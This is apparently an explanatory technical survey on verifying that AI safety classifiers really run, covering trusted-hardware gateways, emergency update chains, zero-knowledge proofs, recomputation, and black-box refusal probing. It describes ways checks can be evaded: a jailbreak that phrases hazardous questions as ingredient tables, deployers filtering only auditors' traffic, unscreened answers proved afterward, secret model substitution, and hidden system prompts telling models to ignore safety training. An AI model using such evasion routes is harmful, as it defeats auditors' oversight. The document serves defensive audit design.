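Some deployers send their requests through a gateway, a service that chooses among several companies' models and forwards each request to one of them. The gateway's operator can read everything and can substitute a cheaper model or alter an answer. Two papers from 2026 describe gateways that run in a TEE to prevent this.

In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the protected part as small as possible. This part forwards requests and answers unchanged, and only to addresses fixed in the measured program. A program on the user's machine checks the measurement before releasing any text. The code that handles the text is 851 lines long, so a customer could realistically read it or have an AI coding tool do so. When the team planted ten faults, one such tool found eight and another found all ten. The gateway added about 6 milliseconds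 to small requests.

This gateway has no safety filter. Adding a classifier would give auditors much more code to read, and they couldn't read its weights the way they read code. The design also leaves no signed record for later use, because it protects the live connection.

*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes a gateway that produces such a record. The customer states in advance which providers and models the gateway may use, and which failures allow it to switch to another. After each answer, the enclave signs a record that binds the request, the customer's conditions, every attempt the gateway made, the complete answer, and the charge. In a test, the customer's software rejected a record that left out a failed first attempt. The team also completed 30 live requests through Amazon's enclaves.

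Neither design shows what the provider does with the request. Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest. Wang and Tian's record can show that the gateway requested a model by name from a particular company, but they say the name doesn't prove which model answered. By the same reasoning, it doesn't prove that the provider's safety filter ran.

Providers often attach filter exemptions to accounts, and in Xie and colleagues' system the untrusted operator could still send a request through one of its accounts with weaker filtering. Wang and Tian's conditions specify the account, which prevents this, but only the provider can say what exemptions that account has. The remaining gap would close if the provider ran its own model and filter in a TEE and the gateway refused to forward requests anywhere else. Xie and colleagues leave that to future work.

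### An emergency update

A chain of proofs that identifies one exact program breaks whenever someone improves that program. For example, the developer of the chemistry classifier might learn that people are getting past version 7 by writing their questions as tables of ingredients.

| Time | Step | Change to the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:00 | The developer finishes version 8. | The classifier has a new hash. |
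| Monday 20:00 | Two builders produce the enclave program and get the same result. | There is a new measurement, which the builders sign and log. |
| Monday 21:00 | An enclave runs the auditor's secret test. Version 8 stops 188 of 200 hazardous requests and blocks 65 of 1,000 ordinary ones. | The log gains a test result, but no human has reviewed it. |
| Monday 22:00 | The developer approves version 8 for seven days, using authority that the auditor has delegated to it. | Version 8 becomes valid. Version 7 will expire at 22:00 on Tuesday. |
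| Tuesday 6:00 | The firm starts new enclaves, sends new requests to them, and lets the old ones finish their work. | Each new enclave has a new key and a new start-up attestation. |
| Friday 17:00 | The auditor completes a full review. | An ordinary approval replaces the temporary one, or the auditor withdraws it. |

Without delegated approval, the firm would have had to wait for the full review and could not have installed version 8 until about 1:00 on Saturday. The weakness would have stayed open for 112 hours instead of 21. With 20 attempts a day, all successful, the model would have given about 93 hazardous answers instead of 18.

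The drawback of patching quickly is that an unreviewed classifier runs for 83 hours. If the repair had a hidden flaw that cut its blocking rate for other hazardous requests from 95% to 60%, and those requests also came in at 20 a day, about 24 extra requests would get through. With these invented numbers, patching quickly is still better even if the repair is bad. Waiting would be better if few people knew the trick and many more were trying other routes. The automatic test should also catch such a large drop, unless the flaw affects a kind of request the test set doesn't include.

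Withdrawing version 7 is harder than approving version 8. Wang and Tian point out that taking an old enclave out of service does not erase it, and it keeps its keys until it stops. The developer can refuse to release the model's key to any new enclave running version 7, but an enclave already running it has the key in memory. A firm that preferred the old classifier, perhaps because it blocked fewer ordinary questions, could leave that enclave on.

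One solution is to write an expiry into the measured program. Every hour, the enclave would request a signed statement from the developer that its version is still approved, and it would stop answering if none came. Version 7 would then shut down within an hour of its deadline. This requires a clock that the firm can't set, and a failure at the developer's end would eventually stop the assistant for every customer.

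The public log can't show whether a version is still approved, because it never removes an entry. Version 7 will always be there, with a valid proof that the builders once published it. A verifier must therefore also check the developer's current list of approved versions. But to check an answer from Monday afternoon, the verifier needs the list as it stood on Monday, when version 7 was still approved.

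### Approving versions or approving the process

If the auditor approves each version, a certificate means that a named person or firm examined that version of the classifier. But the auditor may not keep up. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that AI systems change so often that a manual assessment is likely to be out of date as soon as it ends, and that software will have to do most of the checking. This argument is reasonable for filters that change every few weeks, but weaker for a chemistry classifier with four releases a year.

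The alternative is to approve the process that signs new versions. The auditor would examine who holds the signing key, which tests a version must pass, and who can override a failure. Any version with the right signature would then count as approved. Xie and colleagues allow for this in their gateway, where customers who don't want to rebuild each release can accept one signed by a key they already trust.

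Engineers can make this even faster by separating the classifier from the program that loads it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a well-designed enclave program can load many different models and may rarely need to change. The program would accept any classifier with a valid signature, and its measurement would stay the same when the classifier is updated from version 7 to version 8. The response record would then have to include the classifier's hash, because the measurement would no longer identify the classifier.

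A *release gate* can enforce the process automatically. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks signed claims about a model, such as its origin and security scan results, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. Each claim refers to the hash of the file it describes, so nobody can reuse a good report for a different file. It is a position paper with no results yet. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) describes a similar gate for software that an AI agent tries to put into production. This gate requires separate signatures from the systems that handle testing, code review and security scanning. Each signature applies to one release and soon expires, and the gate blocks the release if any signature is missing.

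For the chemistry classifier, the gate could require the developer's signature on the new weights, matching results from both builders, and an attested test result of at least 180 refusals out of 200. No party could then release a version alone. But as Salfeld-Nebgen concedes, a valid signature does not make the signed statement true, and the facts can change between the check and the release. The gate also enforces its rule even if the rule is bad.

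Approving the process concentrates the risk in the signing key. A mistake in approving version 8 affects only that version, but anyone who stole the key could approve a classifier that blocks nothing, and every verifier would accept it. Requiring two of three key holders to sign would help, and logging every signature would at least expose the theft afterwards.

Combining the two seems best for the chemistry firm. Routine versions would wait for the auditor, and urgent ones could go out under delegated approval for seven days. The certificate should state which kind of approval the current version has. The auditor should also report how often the developer used delegated approval, because if eleven of the year's twelve updates were "urgent", customers were mostly relying on the developer's word.

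## Proofs that do not rely on trusted hardware

If the chemistry firm extracts its server's signing key, it can forge the start-up attestation and every later response record. Two other methods check the classifier's calculations instead of the machine. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the firm proves that a verdict came from the approved classifier without revealing the classifier's weights. With *recomputation*, an auditor who has the classifier reruns it on a sample of requests and compares the results with the firm's records.

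### A proof of one verdict

A zero-knowledge proof starts from a *commitment*, a short string that, like a hash, locks its owner into the exact contents of a large file. A commitment also lets the owner prove facts about the contents without revealing them. For the hazard classifier, the process could work as follows.

1. The firm publishes *C*, a commitment to the classifier's weights *W*. The developer, which has the same weights, confirms that *C* belongs to an approved version.
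2. A chemist asks a question and the main model drafts an answer. The firm runs the classifier *F* on the combined text *t* and gets a hazard score, *F*(*W*, *t*).
3. The firm produces a proof, *π*, that it knows weights that match *C* and give *t* a score of 0.50 or less.
4. The verifier runs a checking program on *C*, *t* and *π*, which accepts or rejects.

The verifier learns neither the weights nor the exact score, and the input text can stay private too. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a method that hashes the input inside the proof and publishes only the hash, so a regulator could check the verdict on a chemist's question without reading the question.

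The checking program does not rerun the classifier. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the *sumcheck protocol*, which checks such a sum without adding up its terms. As a small example, suppose the firm claims that *g*(*x*, *y*) = 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy* adds up to 9 over the four cases where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

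1. The firm adds up the cases for *y* and sends *p*(*x*) = 7*x* + 1. The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 9, picks a random number, say 5, and computes *p*(5) = 36.
2. The firm sets *x* to 5 and sends *q*(*y*) = 16*y* + 10. The verifier checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 36, picks another random number, say 3, and computes *q*(3) = 58.
3. The verifier checks that *g*(5, 3) is also 58.

A firm that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines cross at most once, so checking at a random number from a very large range would almost certainly expose the lie. Each round halves the number of terms, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion terms. In a real proof, the last step uses the commitment to confirm the values at the random point. The random numbers usually come from a hash of the firm's earlier messages, so the firm can write the whole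 proof alone and anyone can check it later.

### Why neural networks are costly to prove

The prover has to account for every intermediate number the network computes. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion of them for a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters. Proofs also need exact whole numbers, while graphics chips are fast mainly at low-precision arithmetic. Functions such as exponentials add more work, because the prover has to look up each value in a table and prove that the lookup was correct.

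The proof therefore covers a whole-number version of the model, which may behave differently from the version a company normally runs. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose a different next token from the original at 13.7% of positions in a test text. Anthropic had a similar problem with FlashProve, a research system it released in November 2026. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's top choice at every position.

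This matters less for a filter, which returns one verdict instead of hundreds of tokens that each depend on the last. A request near the threshold could still receive either verdict, as with quantisation, so the firm should run the audited whole-number version of the filter in its live service.

### Results for filter-sized models

Filters are often small. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters, and *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes filters trained from Llama-3.1-8B and from the much smaller BERT and GPT-2.

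In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. The table shows more recent results. The figures for DeepProve, zkLLMPoT and Attestable come from Xia and colleagues' survey, and a dash means the survey gives no proof size. The FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a separate project of the same name. The hardware and settings differ too much to compare speeds directly.

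| System | Model | Reported proving time or speed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens a minute | – |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Up to 86 tokens a minute | – |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds, for a random sample of the computation | 8 MiB |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds for 512 tokens, some operations only | – |
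| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens, some operations only | – |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | About 110 tokens a second | 18.8 MB |

Complete proofs exist for GPT-2 and Gemma 3 270M, which are as small as the smallest filters. The evidence is more limited at 8 billion parameters, where *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B with zkPyTorch. All of these are general-purpose models, not safety filters.

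Attestable's speed figures are impressive, but they come from the company's own blog post. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the post doesn't name the proof system or analyse its security, so outsiders can't check the claims.

The top speeds may also overstate how fast these systems are on short questions. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran DeepProve's software on GPT-2 and took 104 seconds for 16 tokens, or 6.5 seconds per token. DeepProve's best reported rate is about a third of a second per token. The machines and settings differed, so text length may explain only part of the gap.

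Nobody seems close to selling such proofs for large commercial models. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them, and rated the method "Requires R&D". FlashProve came out two months later, but Ticong notes that Anthropic labels it an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plans to use it in Claude.

### Proving only the filter

Much of the cost comes from the main model, which the proof can leave out. Suppose the chemistry assistant's main model has 70 billion parameters, a question has 500 tokens and an answer has 300. A 1-billion-parameter classifier reads the question, and then the question together with the draft answer, for a total of 1,300 tokens. Parameters multiplied by tokens gives a rough measure of the work:

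- Main model: 70 billion × 800 = 56 trillion
- Classifier: 1 billion × 1,300 = 1.3 trillion

The classifier uses about 2% as much computing as the main model. Proving took 41 to 50 times as much computing as the original computation in Solberg's tests, and Help Net Security reports 72 to 94 times for FlashProve. At those rates, proving the classifier would take about one to two times as much computing as the main model's answer, while proving the main model would take 41 to 94 times as much. A firm might accept the extra computing for the classifier when the subject is dangerous, but would be unlikely to accept it for the main model. Proving an 8-billion-parameter classifier would take roughly 8 to 17 times the main model's computing, so the advantage would be smaller.

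These estimates are probably too low for short questions, because some of the work doesn't shrink as questions get shorter. When Xia and colleagues measured proofs of fine-tuning, the work needed to confirm the fixed weights stayed almost the same from 64 to 2,048 tokens.

A filter's short output also suits FlashProve, whose default proof covers a single generated token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. That would be enough for a classifier that answers "safe" or "unsafe". However, FlashProve reached its speed by proving 24 texts at once, which implies that each batch took almost four minutes. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, which use part of the network for each token.

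Sable is not zero-knowledge, so it would be a poor choice for a private classifier. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal all of a model's weights. At 96,000 requests a month and two proofs per request, the chemistry firm would produce that many in about three days. A classifier the size of GPT-2 could use a system that hides the weights, such as *zkGPT*, which generated a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds in 2025.

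Some shortcuts in proving a computation suit large models better than safety filters. Song's proofs check random parts of the computation and by default tolerate errors in just under half of it, measured by compute. This is enough to catch a company that substitutes a cheaper model. But a company could reverse a classifier's outputs by changing only its last layer, a small part of the computation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proves a sample of a model's layers, seems to have the same weakness.

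Proving that a linear probe ran correctly is trivial, but its input is the main model's activations, and the firm could feed it invented ones. Ruling that out requires also proving the part of the main model that computed the activations, so a probe doesn't reduce the proving work in the same way.

### Rerunning a sample

Recomputation needs no elaborate mathematics. The firm records each text's hash and verdict, along with a compact record of the classifier's internal values. It has to hand these records over before it learns which requests the auditor will choose. The auditor then picks some at random, obtains the texts, and reruns the classifier. (The number needed depends on how rare a fault the auditor wants to catch.)

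Song objects that customers of a closed model can't do this, because they lack the weights and sometimes part of the text. The objection is weaker in the chemistry case, where the developer already has the classifier and can lend it to an auditor, though someone still has to read the sampled questions.

An auditor who reruns a firm's computation may not get exactly the same numbers, even if the firm is honest. Computers round floating-point numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The firm's machine might score a question at 0.4999 and the auditor's at 0.5001. Ordinary hashes of the two machines' internal values would then be completely different, and the firm would fail the check.

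*TOPLOC* (2025) instead uses a *locality-sensitive* hash, which lets the verifier recognise values that are close but not identical. Its records take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 400 MB a month if each of the chemistry firm's 96,000 monthly requests had 500 tokens. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision with no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a finite set of tests cannot establish that the error rate in a live service would be zero.

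*DiFR* (2025) offers two methods. Token-DiFR checks whether the output tokens are plausible given the same random seed, and it needs batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to work reliably. That suits a chatbot but not a filter that returns one token per request, because the auditor would have to rerun at least 5,000 requests and would learn only about the batch as a whole. Activation-DiFR compares internal values and can detect small deviations from a single token, so it suits a filter better, although the firm has to record information about those values as well as the filter's verdicts.

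A related paper, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), reruns requests on a separate, isolated server to catch an attacker who hides stolen weights in a model's answers. It reports results at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If the same rate applied to the hazard classifier's verdicts, rerunning all 96,000 would produce about ten false alarms a month, few enough for a person to investigate. A successor, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), uses statistical tests that remain valid however often the auditor checks the results.

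*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes another approach, in which the verifier does not need a full copy of the model. The prover commits to all the model's internal values and then reveals a few paths through the network. For Llama-2-7B, which is about the size of Llama Guard 3, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the proof was about 3.4 MB. zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. The newer method is faster because it assumes that different models produce clearly different internal values, which may not hold for a filter that the firm has only slightly retrained. Each proof also reveals some of the weights.

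### Tying the verdict to the released answer

Even with a valid proof about the classifier, the firm could easily cheat in two ways. It could score a harmless text and send the chemist a different one, or score the real text, get a hazardous verdict and send the text anyway, as in flag-only mode. Song's system does not cover external classifiers unless the provider commits to them separately, and even then a proof for each model would not show that the verdict determined what the firm sent.

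The proof has to include the text the chemist received. If *x* is the question and *r* is the released answer, the firm should prove both parts of this statement together:

*d* = Hash(*x*, *r*) and *F*(*W*, (*x*, *r*)) ≤ 0.50

Here *d* is the same hash as in Proof-of-Guardrail. The chemist's software checks it the same way before showing the answer, so the firm can't substitute another text. The firm also can't produce a proof for an answer the classifier scored above the threshold. The proof can leave out the main model because it doesn't matter which model wrote *r*, as long as the approved classifier passed it.

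Waiting for the proof would delay every answer by seconds or minutes. The firm could instead send each answer immediately with a signed receipt containing *d*, the verdict and the time, and supply the proof later. An auditor could also use these receipts for recomputation. If the verdict were false, the receipt would be signed evidence against the firm, but the chemist would already have the answer.

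Late proofs also let a provider run its filter after sending its answers. Song notes that his proofs show that the provider has a correct computation, not which machine performed it, and argues that the provider saves nothing by computing it afterwards. But a provider might skip the filter to answer faster. It could then run the classifier overnight and produce valid proofs for all the harmless answers it had sent unscreened that day.

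Like Proof-of-Guardrail, these checks don't stop a user who wants help with a nerve agent and ignores missing proofs. Hardware attestation at least lets the developer withhold the key to the main model's weights. Zero-knowledge proofs don't give the developer that control, because a firm with a usable copy of the model can run it without proving anything.

An outside gateway could hold back every answer until it had checked the proof. But FlashProve's check takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, while the classifier Llama Guard 3 ran in under half a second in tests by Jin and colleagues. Checking proofs therefore makes sense only if the developer wants to keep the classifier from the gateway; otherwise the gateway would do better to run the classifier directly.

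### How the methods compare

| | Hardware attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing for the classifier | A few percent on well-tuned equipment | About 41 to 94 times the original work | About 1% if the auditor reruns 1% of requests |
| Delay to the answer | About a second in Proof-of-Guardrail | Seconds to minutes, unless the proof comes later | Almost none |
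| What the checker sees | Hashes and the verdict | A commitment, a hash of the text and the verdict | The sampled texts and usually the weights |
| Whom the checker trusts | The chip maker or cloud provider, and whoever keeps the machine | Whoever approved the commitment and wrote the checking program | Whoever reruns the classifier, and the firm's list of requests |

Zero-knowledge proofs require trust in mathematics and software instead of hardware. Solberg warns that the expected commitment, like an expected measurement, must never come from the server. The checking program can also have errors. Anthropic wrote a formal proof of FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security reports that the team won't promise that the paper, the formal version and the running code all match.

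For the chemistry firm, recomputation is the most practical of these additions to hardware attestation because it takes little compute, tolerates ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and can use the receipts the firm already issues. Zero-knowledge proofs would be worth using mainly if the firm kept its own server and nobody could agree on an auditor to see the classifier and the questions.

Both methods can establish identity and execution for the requests they check, but not coverage, because the firm can leave a request off its list and produce no proof for it. They also don't establish continuity, because valid proofs from Monday and Wednesday don't show whether the filters were enabled on Tuesday.

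An auditor also needs separate tests of whether a filter works. *Beyond Red-Teaming* looked for regions of harmful inputs that a filter wrongly treats as safe, and found them in all three of the filters it trained. Even a perfect proof that one of those filters ran would not correct these errors. Xia and colleagues report that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) can prove how a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. An auditor could use this to test the hazard classifier without seeing its weights, but the firm would have to see the test questions to produce the proof, so the auditor would need new questions each time.

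## Testing the service from outside

An auditor with only an ordinary account can get some evidence of whether the chemistry firm's classifier is still on, without any proofs. The auditor sends the assistant hazardous questions, counts how many it refuses, and compares the result with a count from a day when the classifier was known to be on. The firm doesn't have to install anything or even know about the test. Each test question is called a *probe*, a term unrelated here to the linear probes that read a model's activations.

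### The baseline and the arithmetic

The auditor starts by measuring two refusal rates. The first, *b*, is the share of probes the assistant refuses with the classifier on. The auditor could record it while the developer's engineers watch the servers, or while every answer carries a valid hardware proof. The second, *a*, is the share it refuses with the classifier off, which the auditor can measure on the separate server that the filter policy provides for evaluators.

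The rate *a* is well above zero because training teaches the main model to refuse many dangerous requests by itself. Suppose it refuses 70% of the probes and the classifier catches 95%. If their mistakes are independent, only 1.5% of probes get past both (0.05 × 0.30). So *a* is 0.70 and *b* is 0.985.

Now suppose the classifier is off for a fraction *q* of the traffic, and the probes land in that fraction as often as anyone else's requests do. The expected blocking rate is

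(1 − *q*)*b* + *qa* = *b* − *q*(*b* − *a*)

If the classifier is off for a tenth of the traffic, the rate falls from 98% to 95.2%. If it is off for a hundredth, the rate falls to 97.72%, and the auditor has to tell that apart from ordinary luck. Writing *p* for the lower rate, the number of probes needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.645√(*b*(1 − *b*)) + 1.282√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*b* − *p*)]²

The 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 1.282 gives a 90% chance of noticing a real gap.

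| Share of traffic with the classifier off | Probes needed if *a* = 0.70 | Probes needed if *a* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 325 | 51 |
| 5% | 1,090 | 153 |
| 1% | 22,700 | 2,550 |

A gap one-tenth the size takes about 70 times as many probes to find. At 96,000 requests a month, 22,700 probes would be almost a quarter of the firm's normal traffic, and somebody at the firm would surely notice.

The last column shows how much the choice of probes matters. A question that the main model would refuse anyway reveals very little about the classifier. The developer can try a large set of questions with the classifier off and keep mostly those the model answers, which lowers *a*. But whenever such a probe gets through, the auditor receives an answer that the classifier should have blocked.

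The filter policy's monthly minimum of 180 refusals out of 200 is a reasonable check on effect but a poor one on coverage. At these rates, the firm would have about an even chance of passing with the classifier off for 29% of its traffic. The auditor can learn much more from the same 200 probes by comparing the result with the baseline. With the classifier fully on, eight or more probes get through slightly less than 5% of the time. An auditor who treats eight or more as an alarm would detect a 10% gap in coverage in about three months out of four.

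Frequent testing produces more false alarms. An honest firm tested monthly, with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, has a 46% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Keeping that yearly risk at 5% would raise the number of probes needed to detect a 10% gap from 325 to about 530 a month.

The calculation also assumes that *b* is known exactly. A baseline estimated from 200 probes has a standard error of about one percentage point, several times the 0.28-point drop that a 1% gap causes. If the auditor estimates the baseline and the later rate from equal numbers of probes, each estimate needs about 720 probes to detect a 10% gap and about 45,800 to detect a 1% gap.

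Short outages are hard to find in a monthly total. If the auditor sends one probe an hour for 30 days, about 14 of the 720 will get through even if the classifier stays on all month. A six-hour outage adds fewer than two, so the auditor would have to notice that several of the probes that got through were close together.

### What else moves the rate

A model update can change the blocking rate even if nobody touches the classifier. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that updated GPT and Claude models produced substantially fewer default refusals than their predecessors. If the chemistry firm's main model went from refusing 70% of probes to refusing 40%, the share of probes getting past both layers would double from 1.5% to 3%. To the auditor, this would look as if the classifier were off for about 5% of the traffic.

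Replacing the model with one from another developer could have a larger effect. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with openly available weights. Llama models suppressed more unsafe output but also refused more harmless requests, while DeepSeek and Qwen models were more permissive. Each family's tendencies were stable across generations, unlike the refusals of the GPT and Claude models in the other study. An auditor should therefore measure *a* again after every change of model.

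Outsiders can detect changes in a model's refusals without being able to explain them. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published equivalent to a filter test, a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing Israel-related text much more often, without any announcement. Dai and colleagues suggest the increase may be connected to the war in Gaza, but refusals alone can't show whether OpenAI had changed the model, a separate filter or the rules behind them.

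The rate can also depend on how the auditor reaches the service. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put the same 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through their websites and their APIs. One automated judge classified 18% of responses as moderated on each website, but only 9% on Gemini's API and 13% on ChatGPT's. A baseline from the chemistry firm's API would therefore be a poor standard for its website. Account tiers also matter, since an account may have an authorised exemption.

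When the filter works by rerouting a request, the user still gets an answer, so it is unclear whether to count the request as blocked. The auditor has to decide this before the test, and then look for the notice that the request was rerouted.

Even ordinary refusals are hard to count. In the *Dual Standards* study, human annotators agreed with one of the automated judges about which response was more moderated in only 14% of the ChatGPT cases. A separate classifier labelled 82% of the website responses as moderated, compared with 18% for the judge. Part of that difference arises because the judge compared pairs of responses and the classifier rated each one alone. An auditor who changed counting methods between January and July could easily create an apparent drop in refusals much larger than the one a missing filter causes. The safest course is to keep the original answers and score both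 sets again with the same method.

The auditor could avoid much of this trouble if the assistant labeled the classifier's refusals distinctly. The main model's own refusals would no longer count, so *a* would be zero and *b* would be 0.95. Finding a 10% gap would then take about 73 probes, and finding a 1% gap would take about 4,850. But the firm controls the label and could attach it to any refusal, so labeling helps mainly to catch honest mistakes.

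### Tests for substituted models

Researchers have studied in more depth a similar problem, in which a company that sells access to an expensive model can secretly answer some requests with a cheaper one. The customer sees only the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) tested the methods then available for detecting this, and most did badly against subtle substitutions.

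One such substitute is a quantised copy of the advertised model. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its quantised version, but accuracy stayed around 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model what it was gave the family name at best, and a system prompt could make it name a different model. A statistical comparison of the two sets of outputs worked for some larger models, but did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute. Exact comparison also failed because, even with randomness turned off, none of the 100 test queries produced the same text from commercial services as from the researchers' own copy.

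#### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more sensitive method. The auditor sends an ordinary user's question once to the service and 100 times to a trusted local copy of the model, scores every answer by how unusual its words are for the local model, and ranks the service's answer against the other 100. If the service runs the same model, its ranks over many questions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. If it runs a different model, they tend to bunch up.

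This test was good at finding hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training. Its average chance of detecting them was 86% to 90%, across substitution rates from 0% to 100% of traffic. The test also picked up fine-tuning on harmful answers within the first pass through the training data. It remained poor at detecting mild quantisation, with average detection rates of 5% to 13%.

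#### API-TAIL

Honest companies run the same model with different settings, so a test that expects one exact pattern can accuse them wrongly. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to allow for this. For each answer, a local copy of the model computes

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √Σ*σ*ₜ²

Here *s*ₜ measures how surprising the *t*-th token is under the model, *H*ₜ is the expected value of *s*ₜ at that point, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. A score of 3 means the answer is three standard deviations more surprising than a typical one. The test has four steps.

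1. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and keeps one answer to each.
2. The local copy scores the answers at many values of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are.
3. The auditor picks the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. This removes differences that affect all the answers together, as most honest settings do.
4. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would explain. In the experiments, the limit was between five and eight.

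The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% for any of the 26 ordinary honest services in the study. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution of 10% of the answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. But the test detected one way of serving an older version of the same model at most 7% of the time, even when that version supplied a quarter of the answers. The researchers built the dishonest services themselves by mixing answers from different models, so the study doesn't show how well the test would work against a company trying to evade it.

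Mei and colleagues report that the rank-based test never detected a 10% substitution in short answers once they required it to tolerate the same range of honest settings. They used their own adaptation of this rival method, so the result may somewhat understate how well it works. Still, the added tolerance plausibly explains the failure, because a test that has to ignore many harmless differences will also ignore some harmful ones.

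### What carries over to filters

These tests would not detect it if the chemistry firm switched off its classifier, because they use ordinary questions, which the classifier nearly always lets through. Removing the classifier changes the answers only to hazardous questions, and there each probe gives the auditor a single yes or no instead of hundreds of tokens to analyse. The success of API-TAIL with 200 requests therefore doesn't mean that 200 probes would find a filter that is off for 10% of traffic.

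Some cheaper tests compare a service with its own past behavior instead of with a local copy. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A shift in the averages reveals a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the services on OpenRouter supplied the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), by many of the same researchers, describes a method that needs only text. It found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days, at a projected cost of 52 cents a year per service for hourly checks. But both methods would also fail to detect that a separate classifier had been switched off, because the classifier has no effect on how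 the main model continues "x".

They are more useful for the layers inside the main model or its instructions. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A change like that could show up in the probabilities, as could retraining that weakened a model's refusals. An auditor would still need other evidence to find the cause, because the test can also detect a change when the model runs on a new graphics chip.

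Testing against a range of honest settings does apply here. An auditor who records a baseline on a single quiet day may mistake normal variation for a missing filter. It would be better to measure the rate on several days, through each access route and with each approved version, and to raise an alarm only when a later result is too low for all of these baselines. This reduces false alarms but requires more probes, for the same reason that the rank-based test lost power.

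A trusted copy could also be used here, because the developer has both the main model and the classifier and could run a reference service with the classifier on. The auditor would send each question to both the deployed service and the reference service and compare the verdicts. Recorded baselines are most precise when the auditor repeats the same questions, but repetition makes those questions easier to recognise. A reference service avoids this problem because every question can be new. Model updates also matter less, because the developer can update both copies.

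The reference service would need the firm's system prompt, which the developer must already approve. Mei and colleagues found that in 79% to 99% of audits, API-TAIL flagged a service that was running the right model but openly added its own system prompt.

### When the deployer recognises the test

The arithmetic so far assumes that the classifier treats the auditor's questions like everyone else's. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider who recognises an audit can answer the auditor's requests with the genuine model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. A deployer can likewise apply a filter only to the auditor's requests. The *q* in the formula then describes only the auditor's traffic, and if it is zero there, more probes don't help.

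#### Probes that resemble normal use

Auditors can try to make their probes hard to recognise. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to do this, using natural questions that the auditor sends only once. They concede that they haven't tested it against a provider who knows the method.

Filter probes are hard to disguise because they have to be hazardous, and few customers of a chemistry assistant ask hazardous questions. An auditor can hide them in longer conversations about ordinary laboratory work. This works best against a firm that cut its filter to save money, since finding the probes would mean screening every conversation, the expense it wanted to avoid. It does little against a firm that has exempted one customer, because that firm only has to check the account name to decide whether to apply the filter.

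#### Varied accounts

Auditors can also open accounts under several names, with different payment methods and patterns of use. This should expose a firm that gives special treatment to one known auditor. But an auditor can't easily pass for a pharmaceutical company with a negotiated contract and years of history.

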